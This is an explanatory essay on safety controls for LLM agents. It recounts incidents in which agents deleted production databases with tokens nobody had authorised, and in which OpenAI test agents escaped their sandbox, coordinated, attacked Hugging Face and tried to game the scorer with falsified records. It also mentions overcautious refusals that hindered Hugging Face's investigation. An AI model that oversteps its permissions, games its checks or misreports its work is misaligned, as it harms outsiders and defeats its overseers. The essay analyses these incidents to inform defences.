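# Safety Controls and Guardrails for LLM Agents Before Wide Release

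## How LLM agents act, and what a guardrail is

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) run in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, the model receives the result, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Companies use agents to write and run code, answer customers, update records and make payments. Because an agent takes actions as well as producing text, its mistakes can delete files or send money to the wrong person. Developers therefore add controls: written instructions, requests for human approval, automatic checks, isolated environments, monitoring and gradual release. People often use the word "guardrail" loosely for many of these controls, and what a guardrail can prevent depends a good deal on where in the loop it operates.

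### One refund, step by step

For example, a shop might let an agent handle refunds. A customer writes that her $80 coffee grinder arrived broken and asks for her money back. Her account also holds an order for a $640 espresso machine, which works fine. The shop's policy allows the agent to refund up to $100 by itself. Larger refunds need a member of staff.

The agent has two parts, a model and a harness. The model reads and produces text, including tool calls, which are structured requests to run a command, query a service or change a file. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that carries out these calls and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* works through a very similar case, and the tool names below come from it.

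1. The harness assembles a prompt: the shop's instructions, a list of the available tools, and the customer's message.
2. The model produces a call to `verify_identity` with the customer's details. The harness runs the check and adds the result to the prompt: the identity matches, and the account has two orders.
3. The model, run again on the longer prompt, produces a call to `process_refund` with the grinder's order number and the amount 80. The harness passes this to the payment system, and $80 leaves the shop's account.
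4. The harness adds "refund completed" to the prompt. The model produces a call to `send_confirmation`, and the harness sends the email.
5. The model produces plain text with no tool call, telling the customer that her money is on its way. With no tool call to run, the loop ends.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent, where a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The model receives the full history again on each pass through the loop. GitHub's *The agent loop* lists the contents of that history for its Copilot command-line tool: the instructions, the user's message and every earlier call and result. In a long task the harness may have to condense this history, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once.

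In step 3, the model produced a short piece of structured text, and the harness moved the money. Most of the controls on agents depend on the gap between the text and the payment. Anthropic's developer guide *How the agent loop works* explains that developers can intercept a tool call in this gap and change or block it. If the call is blocked, the model receives the refusal as if it were the tool's result, and the loop continues. The model then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

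### Wrong answers and wrong actions

Earlier customer-service bots could only talk. Air Canada's chatbot told a bereaved customer that he could book a flight immediately and claim a partial refund within 90 days, which the airline's policy did not allow. The airline had to honour the invented policy, as Tom's Guide's *Air Canada tried to claim it wasn't responsible* recounts. The wrong answer cost the airline money only after the customer had believed it, bought a ticket and filed a claim, so staff had a chance to step in and at least settle the matter early.

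An agent with a refund tool takes those chances away, because it can issue a refund without anyone having to believe what it says. Digital Today reports a case described by Suja Viswesan, a vice president at IBM, in which a customer-service agent ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own.

An agent can also take a wrong action and still give an answer that looks right. Anthropic separates the agent's closing message from the outcome, which is the state in which the agent leaves the environment. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. In the shop, the agent could promise $80 in its closing message when the payment system had sent $640, and someone who read only the message would not notice the error.

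Some tools carry more of this risk than others. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* distinguishes tools that fetch data, such as a database query, from tools that take action, such as sending an email or updating a record. Refunding the wrong order may be hard to undo, whereas looking it up only wastes a second.

### What counts as a guardrail

A guardrail is a check or limit on what an agent reads or does that applies regardless of the model's own judgement. It can block, change, escalate or flag those inputs and actions. A second model, a person or a line of code may do the checking.

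Sources use the word "guardrail" differently. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* uses it only for automatic checks and treats a person's approval as a separate mechanism. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) uses it for checks built around the model, and divides these into checks that rely on another model and checks that rely on fixed logic. The broad definition covers all of these and the sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, networks and credentials an agent can reach.

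It leaves out safety training, in which a developer changes the model itself by training it on examples and feedback until it avoids harmful acts more often. Better models break fewer rules. On τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, Hong and colleagues found violations in 52% of runs with OpenAI's GPT-4o and in 20% with the later GPT-5. Both models are old by now, and they differ in much more than safety training. But training only makes violations less likely, so it cannot guarantee a shop that no refund above $100 will ever go out without approval.

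A written instruction is not a guardrail either. The shop can put "never refund more than $100 without approval" in the prompt, but this only adds text to the model's input, and the model may not follow it. OpenAI's Codex has both an instruction and a limit. Bolin explains that the harness adds a message to the prompt describing the sandbox and when the agent should ask permission. That message only informs the model. The limits come from the sandbox, which covers only the command-running tool that Codex supplies, so tools from other providers have to enforce their own. Hong and colleagues tested agents on rules that software could have enforced. When the rules appeared only in the prompt, agents broke them in between 20% and 78% of tasks.

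An audit comes too late to count as a guardrail. If an accountant reads the week's refunds on Friday and finds that the agent refunded $640 on Tuesday for a machine that works, she can try to recover the money and have someone fix the agent, but she cannot stop the payment. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on checking agents' plans, sorts methods by whether the check happens before an action, while the agent runs, or after the fact. The boundary is a little blurry in practice, because a monitor that reads the log a minute behind the agent cannot stop the last refund but may well stop the next one.

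### Where a control can act

The refund offers five places to intervene. The last of them concerns the trajectory, the full sequence of an agent's steps in one task.

| Point | In the refund case | What a control could do there |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The customer's message, before the model reads it | Turn away a request that has nothing to do with the shop |
| Proposed action | The `process_refund` call, before the harness runs it | Block an amount above $100, or hold it for a member of staff |
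| Execution environment | The payment account that the tool uses | Refuse any payment above $100, whatever the harness sends |
| Result | The text that comes back from a tool | Flag suspicious text before the model reads it |
| Whole trajectory | Every step so far | Stop the task at the third $90 refund to one customer |

Suppose the model picks the wrong order and proposes a refund of $640. Checking the customer's message would not catch the mistake, because the message is harmless and no amount exists yet. Checking the closing reply would be too late, because the payment has already been made. The $100 limit would stop this refund. But if the wrong order were a $70 kettle, the refund would be under the limit, and stopping it would require a check that compares the proposed action with what the customer asked for.

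Where a check runs matters even more when several agents pass work to each other. In OpenAI's development kit, input checks run only for the first agent in the chain, and output checks run only for the agent that writes the final answer. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put the check next to the tool that has the side effect. The kit lets developers attach checks to the tool itself, one that runs before the tool and another that runs on its output.

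Human approval also applies to the proposed action. In OpenAI's example, a support agent proposes cancelling an order. The software records the request without executing it and saves the state of the run. When someone approves or rejects the cancellation, perhaps hours later, the run resumes from the saved state.

Controls need to cover the trajectory as well as each action, because actions that look fine one at a time can add up to something bad or come in the wrong order. Dantas and colleagues mention the rule that authentication must come before access to data. In the shop, an $80 refund call looks the same whether or not an identity check came before it, so a control needs a record of the earlier steps to tell the difference. A cruder control is to cap the trajectory's length. Anthropic lets developers set a maximum number of rounds of tool use, or a maximum spend on running the model,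 but neither cap is on by default.

The result is on the list because of prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content that an agent reads, such as a web page, file or email, to divert the agent from the user's task. It can work because the model receives its instructions and the content it is meant to examine as one body of text, with no dependable way to tell them apart.

A tool that only fetches data can still be dangerous if the data leads the model to propose a harmful action two steps later. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that automatically checks both what the company's coding agent reads and what it does. The check on actions matters even when the data is harmless, because an agent can also propose a harmful step by mistake or by going too far in trying to help.

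### The two error rates

A guardrail that allows some actions and blocks others can make two kinds of error. Its false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it allows, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks.

Suppose the shop's agent proposes ten refunds in a morning. Eight are fine and two are bad. The guardrail blocks one of the bad refunds and misses the other, and it also blocks two of the eight good ones:

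- false-negative rate = 1 missed / 2 dangerous = 50%
- false-positive rate = 2 blocked / 8 harmless = 25%

Neither calculation divides by ten, though that is an easy mistake to make. The guardrail handled seven of the ten refunds correctly but let half the bad ones through. Both rates are needed to judge it, because the shop could reduce the false-negative rate to zero by blocking every refund, but the false-positive rate would then be 100% and the agent would be useless.

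Anthropic tested the check on actions in auto mode. The check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls from employees' work. It let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions, which are steps the agent took to help the user that went beyond what the user had authorised. The 17% is a rough figure because it represents only about nine actions, and two more misses would have raised it by about four percentage points.

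The rarity of dangerous actions also matters, and these two rates do not measure it. If ten calls in 10,000 were dangerous, a guardrail with Anthropic's rates would stop about eight of them and block about 40 harmless calls. Most of its alarms would be false, even though it would let almost all harmless calls through. How much this matters depends on the consequences of a false alarm. A coding agent can often find another route within seconds, but a customer whose refund gets stuck may have to wait for a person.

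### The stages before wide release

Developers usually release a system in stages, so "before wide release" can refer to several situations. In internal use, only the developer's staff have access to the system. In a limited preview, a restricted group of outsiders can use it, usually with warnings. An opt-in feature is available to any eligible user who turns it on, and a default setting applies to everyone who has not turned it off.

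Anthropic released auto mode in stages during 2026. Auto mode lets Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, work without asking the user to approve each step. Instead, an action classifier (a model that judges whether a proposed action should be allowed) approves the steps. In March, Anthropic offered auto mode as a research preview to Team plan customers, who had to turn it on themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that the classifier might still allow some risky actions and recommended using isolated environments. On August 14, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Enterprise and API customers still had to opt in. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps on the same three plans.

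The stages can overlap. In late August, the feature was on by default for Anthropic's staff and for customers on some paid plans, but opt-in for customers on others.

Each stage of a release changes how many people a mistake can reach and how much those people know. Someone who turns on a preview has probably seen the warning, while someone who gets the same feature by default may never have thought about it. The shop could try its refund agent on employees' own orders, then on a few hundred customers, then behind a button marked "try our assistant", before letting it answer everyone who writes in. An error that costs $640 once during the staff trial could cost that much many times a day when the agent answers everyone.

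## How agents go wrong

In its March 2026 account of auto mode, Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. Any of them could lead the shop's refund agent to refund $640 for an espresso machine that works.

An overeager agent understands the request but goes too far in trying to help. It might refund the customer's whole account because she sounds upset. An agent makes an honest mistake when it gets a fact wrong, often about how far an action's effects will reach. It might mix up two order numbers or take a shared database for a test copy. In a prompt injection, a document attached to the complaint might contain hidden instructions to refund everything. A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. It might give out refunds to get high satisfaction ratings, even though the policy in its prompt forbids them.

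Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see misaligned models in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for misalignment. It tuned its action classifier to catch overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, because internal testing had produced real examples of both. The classifier doesn't need to identify the cause of a harmful action, because blocking the action works whatever the cause. The cause matters more afterwards, when someone has to stop the problem from recurring. Clearer order labels would help an agent that confuses two orders, but not one that reads the labels correctly and refunds the machine anyway.

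### Three hard cases

Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour, and some of the entries are hard to assign to a single cause.

In one case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code project, and it can exist on the user's machine, on a shared server, or both. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic's classifier would block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the local copies. If the model thought the request covered the server, it made an honest mistake. If its reasoning noted the ambiguity and it went ahead anyway, it was overeager. The two can be hard to distinguish, and Anthropic itself describes a deletion of this kind as the result of "a misinterpreted instruction"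 but also attributes it to overeagerness.

The search for credentials is easier to classify. An agent hit an authentication error partway through a task. Instead of asking the user for access, it searched settings and configuration files for other access tokens, which someone might have set up for another purpose. The agent need not have believed anything false to do this. Anthropic would call the behavior overeager, since the agent was still working on the user's task. But an agent gathering access for a goal of its own, or following instructions hidden in a file, could make exactly the same tool calls.

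In the third case, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent looked up the running jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else. Picking the wrong job would be an honest mistake, but acting on a guess when it could have asked was overeager. If the guess had been right, the user would probably have been pleased and nobody would have logged the incident, even though the agent would have taken the same risk with a colleague's work.

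Anthropic's classifier avoids these puzzles by checking what the user authorised. It treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

### A production database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live production database, which customers depend on. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave a first-hand account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

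The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data, using an access token from an unrelated file. Crane's team had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete data. Railway's system carried out the request without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups.

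The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026). Railway later recovered the database.

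This looks like both overeagerness and an honest mistake. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything or use that token. It also seems to have misjudged the scope. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence because a model generates such an explanation after the event, and it may not match what led to the action.

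In an earlier case, in July 2025, an agent from Replit, another coding company, reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the agent afterwards described a "catastrophic failure on my part". The agent also told the user that he could not restore the data. Vanlightly recounts on his website that the user tried anyway and got everything back.

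The PocketOS agent's instructions already prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested. Crane concluded that the systems an agent acts on have to enforce the limits, and Railway made changes of that kind. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database*, Railway's Abdelwahab explains that customers who deleted a volume through the website already had 48 hours to undo it, while deletions requested by software took effect at once. Railway extended the 48 hours to software requests and also delayed the deletion of backups.

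The two companies disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but that Railway's set-up process made it easy to create one with too much access, and he promised to review that process. The 48-hour delay helps whichever account is correct, and it would help just as much if the agent had deleted the data for some other reason.

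### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the tests to prepare for releasing models safely, using a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, the agent is given a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a secret string, called a flag.

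OpenAI reduced the safeguards to measure the most its models could do. According to its August technical report, the agents ran without the classifiers that block risky cyber work in OpenAI's products. They also lacked the usual production instructions and the automatic review of tool calls that need extra permissions. Some could use far more computation for reasoning than OpenAI's customers can. The main remaining barrier was a sandbox, which was supposed to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other.

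About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to customers with its normal safeguards in place.

OpenAI had several warnings. Since May, agents in training had been leaving each other notes on an internal service meant only for installing software.

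| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent use the notes as a message board, and saw agents reach the internet against the rules | The leaders who handled the July 5 alert were not aware of the message board or its significance |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
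| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts | OpenAI stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

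The rebuild had wiped the message board, but by July 8 agents had set up a new one and regained access to the internet. Between July 11 and July 13 they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained internal credentials, and copied four private code repositories and some private data. On July 19 agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

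The programmer Willison notes on his blog that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety checks blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. This false positive hindered the investigation, and the company switched to a model it could run itself.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI invited three outside researchers, two from METR (an organisation that evaluates AI models) and one from Redwood Research (an AI safety group), to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. In the busiest period, over 90% of the agents on the board joined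 in, most of them soon after finding it.

Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But some had read the ExploitGym paper, and the agents came to believe that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They then spent days trying to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. Most hoped mainly to find clues about the scorer at Hugging Face, rather than answers to the tasks.

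Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to sort the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour. About 60% gave understanding the scorer or getting its code as their main reason, and about 30% gave finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The researchers did not have time to check this sorting carefully, and OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. The agents' belief about the scorer was wrong. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so their scores did not improve, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges.

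Task difficulty was a major factor. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some were probably impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Training also contributed. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for going outside a task's limits to get results, and that this behaviour became more common during one of the training runs for the research model.

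Many of the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope. One noted this, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it considered this social engineering. But Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered it.

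OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made this estimate after it knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if people act on it. On June 27, the on-call staff received an alert, traced it to the right test and let the test continue.

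### Limits of the outside investigation

Wijk and colleagues had good access in some respects. They read from a set of about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, and they believe the set covers over 90% of the message board activity between July 7 and July 13. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its model for the analysis.

But they spent only six days at OpenAI and had agreed in advance to seven questions and a fixed range of dates. Their remit excluded the events in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the origins of the behaviour in training and the quality of OpenAI's response, so they did not check the claim about earlier alerts. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, although they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. They could not run the research model, so they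 could not test how it would behave in slightly different conditions.

The transcripts were also far too long to read, so the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them. Agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The researchers caught it making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was describing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts also contained tool calls that agents had falsified. The falsifications the researchers found were small and obvious tests, but more careful ones would have been harder to detect. The broad course of events is fairly certain because OpenAI and Hugging Face also investigated it, but the counts of motives are much less certain.

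### Which cause fits

The agents were not doing what they had been asked, though some commentators denied that they had misbehaved. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said the model "was doing what it was asked". Newport argued similarly in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* that breaking into servers is what ExploitGym systems are built to do. A LessWrong post, *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face weren't just...*, objected that the public ExploitGym instructions require the agent to use one particular flaw against one particular target. OpenAI has not published the exact instructions it used, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, but Wijk and colleagues confirmed that they restricted agents to the intended flaw and warned that other approaches would fail.

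Newport's other criticism, that OpenAI was sloppy, is more convincing. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, similarly calls the incident a systems problem more than an alignment problem. Even the LessWrong post, which argues that the models were misaligned, describes the incident as stronger evidence of poor containment and monitoring than of failed alignment techniques. Although poor containment explains why the agents succeeded, it doesn't explain why they tried.

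Honest mistakes explain part of that. The agents were wrong about the scorer, and might otherwise have submitted their flags and stopped. But they had correctly identified the limits of their permission, and wrote that a target was out of scope before attacking it.

The attack resembles prompt injection in some ways. OpenAI lists agents adopting goals from other agents as one of the contributing factors. When one agent hesitated over whether to run unauthorised code, another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. As in prompt injection, text from an untrusted source steered agents away from their assigned tasks. But there was no outside attacker. The first agents on the board began looking for ways to cheat before there were any messages to read, so the messages may help explain how the attack spread so fast but don't explain how it began.

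That leaves overeagerness and misalignment. The case for overeagerness is that the agents started from a task OpenAI had given them and mostly kept trying to pass it. One reader of the LessWrong post made this point about two similar incidents, including one in which a model ran out of computing credits and found free computing power online against its instructions. But Anthropic's definition of overeagerness requires the agent to be genuinely trying to help the user. OpenAI wanted to know whether its models could exploit particular flaws, and a forged pass would have given it a false answer. It is also hard to see how it helped OpenAI when some agents risked or gave up their own tasks to run experiments for the others, often believing that their own score was already lost.

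Misalignment seems to fit best, but people use the word in different ways. Fortune (2026) defines it as behaviour the user did not intend, which would also cover overeager agents. OpenAI calls the incident "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario". It may have been less of an outlier than that suggests, because in May an agent with an ordinary spreadsheet task could not reach the files it needed and tried to break into the same internal service.

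Anthropic's definition is narrower and depends on whether a passing score counts as the model's own goal. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that training on task success gives models such goals, and calls the incident a textbook example. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh described a worse possibility to Fortune, in which a model pretends to pursue the goal it was given while pursuing another. In July, he saw no sign that the agents had schemed or tried to mislead users. The August reports slightly complicate that assessment. They describe extensive efforts to falsify records, though the agents aimed these at the automated scorer and only rarely at people.

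Anthropic's statement that it did not see misaligned models in practice does not strictly conflict with the incident, because Anthropic made it four months earlier and was describing its own models. Researchers would need a detailed account of how OpenAI's agents were trained to say with more confidence what goal the agents had learned. OpenAI has published part of such an account, but the outside researchers had agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose, and OpenAI removed some details of the research model's training from the outside researchers' report.

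## Why developers add controls before wide release, and why some call the risks overstated

The case for adding controls early has five premises:

1. Agents sometimes take harmful actions that nobody authorised.
2. Some of the harm is irreversible, or falls on outsiders.
3. Training and testing do not remove all of it.
4. Controls outside the model prevent a useful share of what remains, at an acceptable cost.
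5. Adding those controls before wide use is cheaper than adding them afterwards.

The conclusion depends on all five. Even if the shop accepts that its agent will sometimes refund $640 by mistake, it could go without a guardrail if a phone call would recover the money or if the guardrail cost more than the lost refunds.

The best-known sceptics are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that people can manage AI with the same kinds of measures that worked for earlier technologies. They reject forecasts of catastrophe and many of the policies based on them. But they still recommend giving AI systems the least access they need, monitoring them, building in fail-safes and making actions reversible. They also mention language models that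 judge whether a proposed action is safe, that is, action classifiers. So the argument over "overstated" risk is mostly about how bad the worst case is and what governments should do about it, and hardly anyone objects to controls like the shop's $100 limit.

In a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology), Narayanan said the framework was still correct "unless and until" a discontinuity arrives, such as self-improving AI.

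### How common the harm is

Few people deny that agents have done damage. Those who call the risks overstated argue that incidents are rare, that newer models cause fewer of them, and that many of the warnings come from companies with products to sell.

Some of the best evidence that models are improving comes from a paper Narayanan and Kapoor co-wrote, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One of their two benchmarks was a simulated customer-service desk, where a language model checked each run for violations such as unauthorised changes and skipped identity checks. The newest models committed far fewer violations than older ones, and severe violations were rare. The most common violation for every model was a wrong charge or refund.

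The benchmark is too small to measure rare failures well. It had 26 usable tasks, and the researchers ran each one five times, for a total of 130 runs. If an agent does something disastrous once in 10,000 tasks, there is about a 1% chance of seeing it in 130 runs. At that rate, a company that handles a million tasks a day would see about 100 such failures daily.

Incident reports have the opposite weakness, because they rarely include a count of the tasks that went well. One exception involves the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* reports that two models the institute was evaluating tried to hack real targets. Pollak, who writes a technology newsletter, counts 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs, some of which deceived real software developers. That is 8% of runs, but there is no reason to expect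 the same rate from an agent that handles refunds.

The programmer Willison predicted that 2026 would bring a "challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents, a reference to the space shuttle lost in 1986. As of August, it had not happened. Anthropic had just reported that none of 720 prompt injection attempts had succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. Willison wrote that he would dearly like to be wrong, but he wanted more independent confirmation.

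Other critics think people have misread actual incidents. Two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Hamiel (2026), a research director at the security company Kudelski Security, called the reaction "more hysterics than reality" in *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident*. He thought OpenAI's announcement read like marketing, though he did not accuse the company of staging a stunt, and he noted that it was short of money and had left out most of the details. He also suspected that the attack had used an enormous amount of computing, which real attackers on a budget might not pay for.

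The August reports partly support Hamiel, because they describe an unreleased model and more computation than customers can buy. But hundreds of agents were involved, which is hard to dismiss as publicity.

Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, argued in Every's *Agents Find a Way* (2026) that such attacks are "leaks, not heists". He said talk of rogue agents misses the point because OpenAI had trained the model to be unusually persistent and then run it without cyber safeguards. Amazon similarly blamed human employees after its coding agent Kiro caused a 13-hour outage in December 2025, according to AI News Digest (2026). Both explanations may well be right, but they place the fault in how people set up and used the agents, which is what guardrails change.

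The suspicion about vendors is reasonable. Forkast cites a survey by Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents, in which 54% of 750 senior technology leaders said their organisation had suffered an AI security incident in the past year. "AI security incident" could mean almost anything. But companies also have reasons to play incidents down, and some of the better evidence comes from the UK institute and Hugging Face, neither of which depends on selling guardrails.

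### Harm that lasts, and harm to outsiders

Agents do most of their work on computers, which usually keep copies of data. PocketOS and the Replit user both got their data back. A sceptic can fairly say that digital damage is usually reversible and that engineers can make more of it reversible, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

However, the ability to undo an agent's actions is itself a control that someone has to build, and recovering PocketOS's data did not help the people who had already arrived to collect a car.

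Harm to people other than the user is a harder problem. Holistic AI (2026), a company that sells AI governance software, describes an Australian man who asked an agent to book him a gym class. He was fourth on the waiting list, so he asked whether the agent could move him up. The agent found that the booking system let it cancel other members' places. It tested this on the person at the top of the list, moved its user up, and could not reverse the cancellation.

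The stakes were tiny, and this is one anecdote from a company with an interest in telling it. But the user got what he wanted, and the loss fell on a stranger who had never agreed to deal with an agent. The user would therefore have had no selfish reason to pay for a guardrail.

Hugging Face, a much larger outsider, had to replace the affected credentials, bring in forensic specialists and report the break-in to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It also advised its users to replace their own access tokens, which gave a little of the work to people even further from OpenAI's tests.

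Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to deal with many accidents, because badly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using. Their main example is self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and did well, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. But they also note that steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies neglected safety while other people bore the consequences, until regulation made the companies bear them. They add that the market works better when people can trace a harm to its cause, as they can with a car crash but often can't with social media.

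By this reasoning, the shop will look after its own refunds without outside pressure. The gym member is less well protected, because she would probably have seen only that her booking had disappeared and might have blamed a glitch.

### What training and testing miss

Narayanan and Kapoor make an attractive argument against the third premise. They say organisations give a system important decisions only after it has done well with less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips "as quickly as possible" ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, so a system that took instructions that literally would never be put in charge of a factory.

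They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that we don't know whether its true level is zero and that further research could settle the question. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements resolved the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to their essay, disputes that anyone can classify risks as speculative and then give them a low priority. The asteroid seems a poor example to support doing so, since a 2% chance was enough to justify more measurement at once.

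In March 2026, Anthropic said it did not currently see misaligned models in practice, which appeared to support the sceptics. Then, in July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during tests meant to show how dangerous the models were. The testing itself caused this accident, whereas the argument about early tests depends on failures doing little harm, as when a robot misbehaves in a workshop.

The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #79* says that Anthropic's agents had also reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. Anthropic's statement could still be true, because an agent can break out of an environment through overeagerness alone. But such a statement covers only the models and situations a developer has examined so far, so it is a weak basis for deciding what controls the next model needs.

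Sceptics can reply that the conditions in July were extreme, which is a good reason not to use the incident to estimate how often an ordinary agent goes wrong. But the third premise is only that some harmful behaviour survives training and testing, and one clear case is enough to show that.

The two sides also disagree less than one might expect. Narayanan and Kapoor do not trust training to stop people from misusing models, because a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud. They want the main defences against both misuse and misalignment to be outside the model.

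Even a well-behaved agent is hard to certify by testing. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents often succeeded at a task on one run and failed it on another, even though the researchers had turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output where they could. The shop's agent might handle a tricky refund correctly on Monday and get the same one wrong on Tuesday.

### Whether ordinary security is enough

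Many security specialists would say that none of this requires a new kind of control. Hamiel wants companies to harden anything that takes in outside data, manage their credentials properly and watch their logs. He points out that the attack on Hugging Face produced more than 17,000 recorded events, which gave defenders plenty to detect. A narrower access token would have saved PocketOS's database without any AI-based checks.

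This is largely correct, but it hardly counts against the fourth premise, because sandboxes and narrow credentials are guardrails in the broad sense. Someone who says that ordinary security suffices agrees that outside controls work and is arguing about which ones to use.

Ordinary security limits on accounts and amounts, however, would not catch the mistaken refund for a $70 kettle. Catching it requires checking the request as well as the action.

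A more worrying problem is that the agents keep improving. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated the July incident, told Axios in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that focusing only on securing test environments was a "losing battle". She argued that a company can strengthen its sandboxes, but its agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for new holes if they have the same motives. She wants developers to change those motives and agree on common standards. Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic because better AI also helps defenders, who can examine the inside of the system they are trying to control.

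The events of July support Cotra's view, at least for the strongest models running with reduced safeguards, because OpenAI's repairs kept the agents off the internet for only about a day. The shop uses a released model on simple tasks, so ordinary security probably protects it from most of the danger.

Controls can also do harm. Hamiel compares guardrails to wrapping paper, because people who follow the rules leave them in place and everyone else tears them off. He mainly means the refusals built into commercial models, like those that hindered Hugging Face's investigation. PromptArmor's *How OpenAI Hacked Hugging Face* quotes Hugging Face's complaint that the guardrails on Anthropic's models "treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one".

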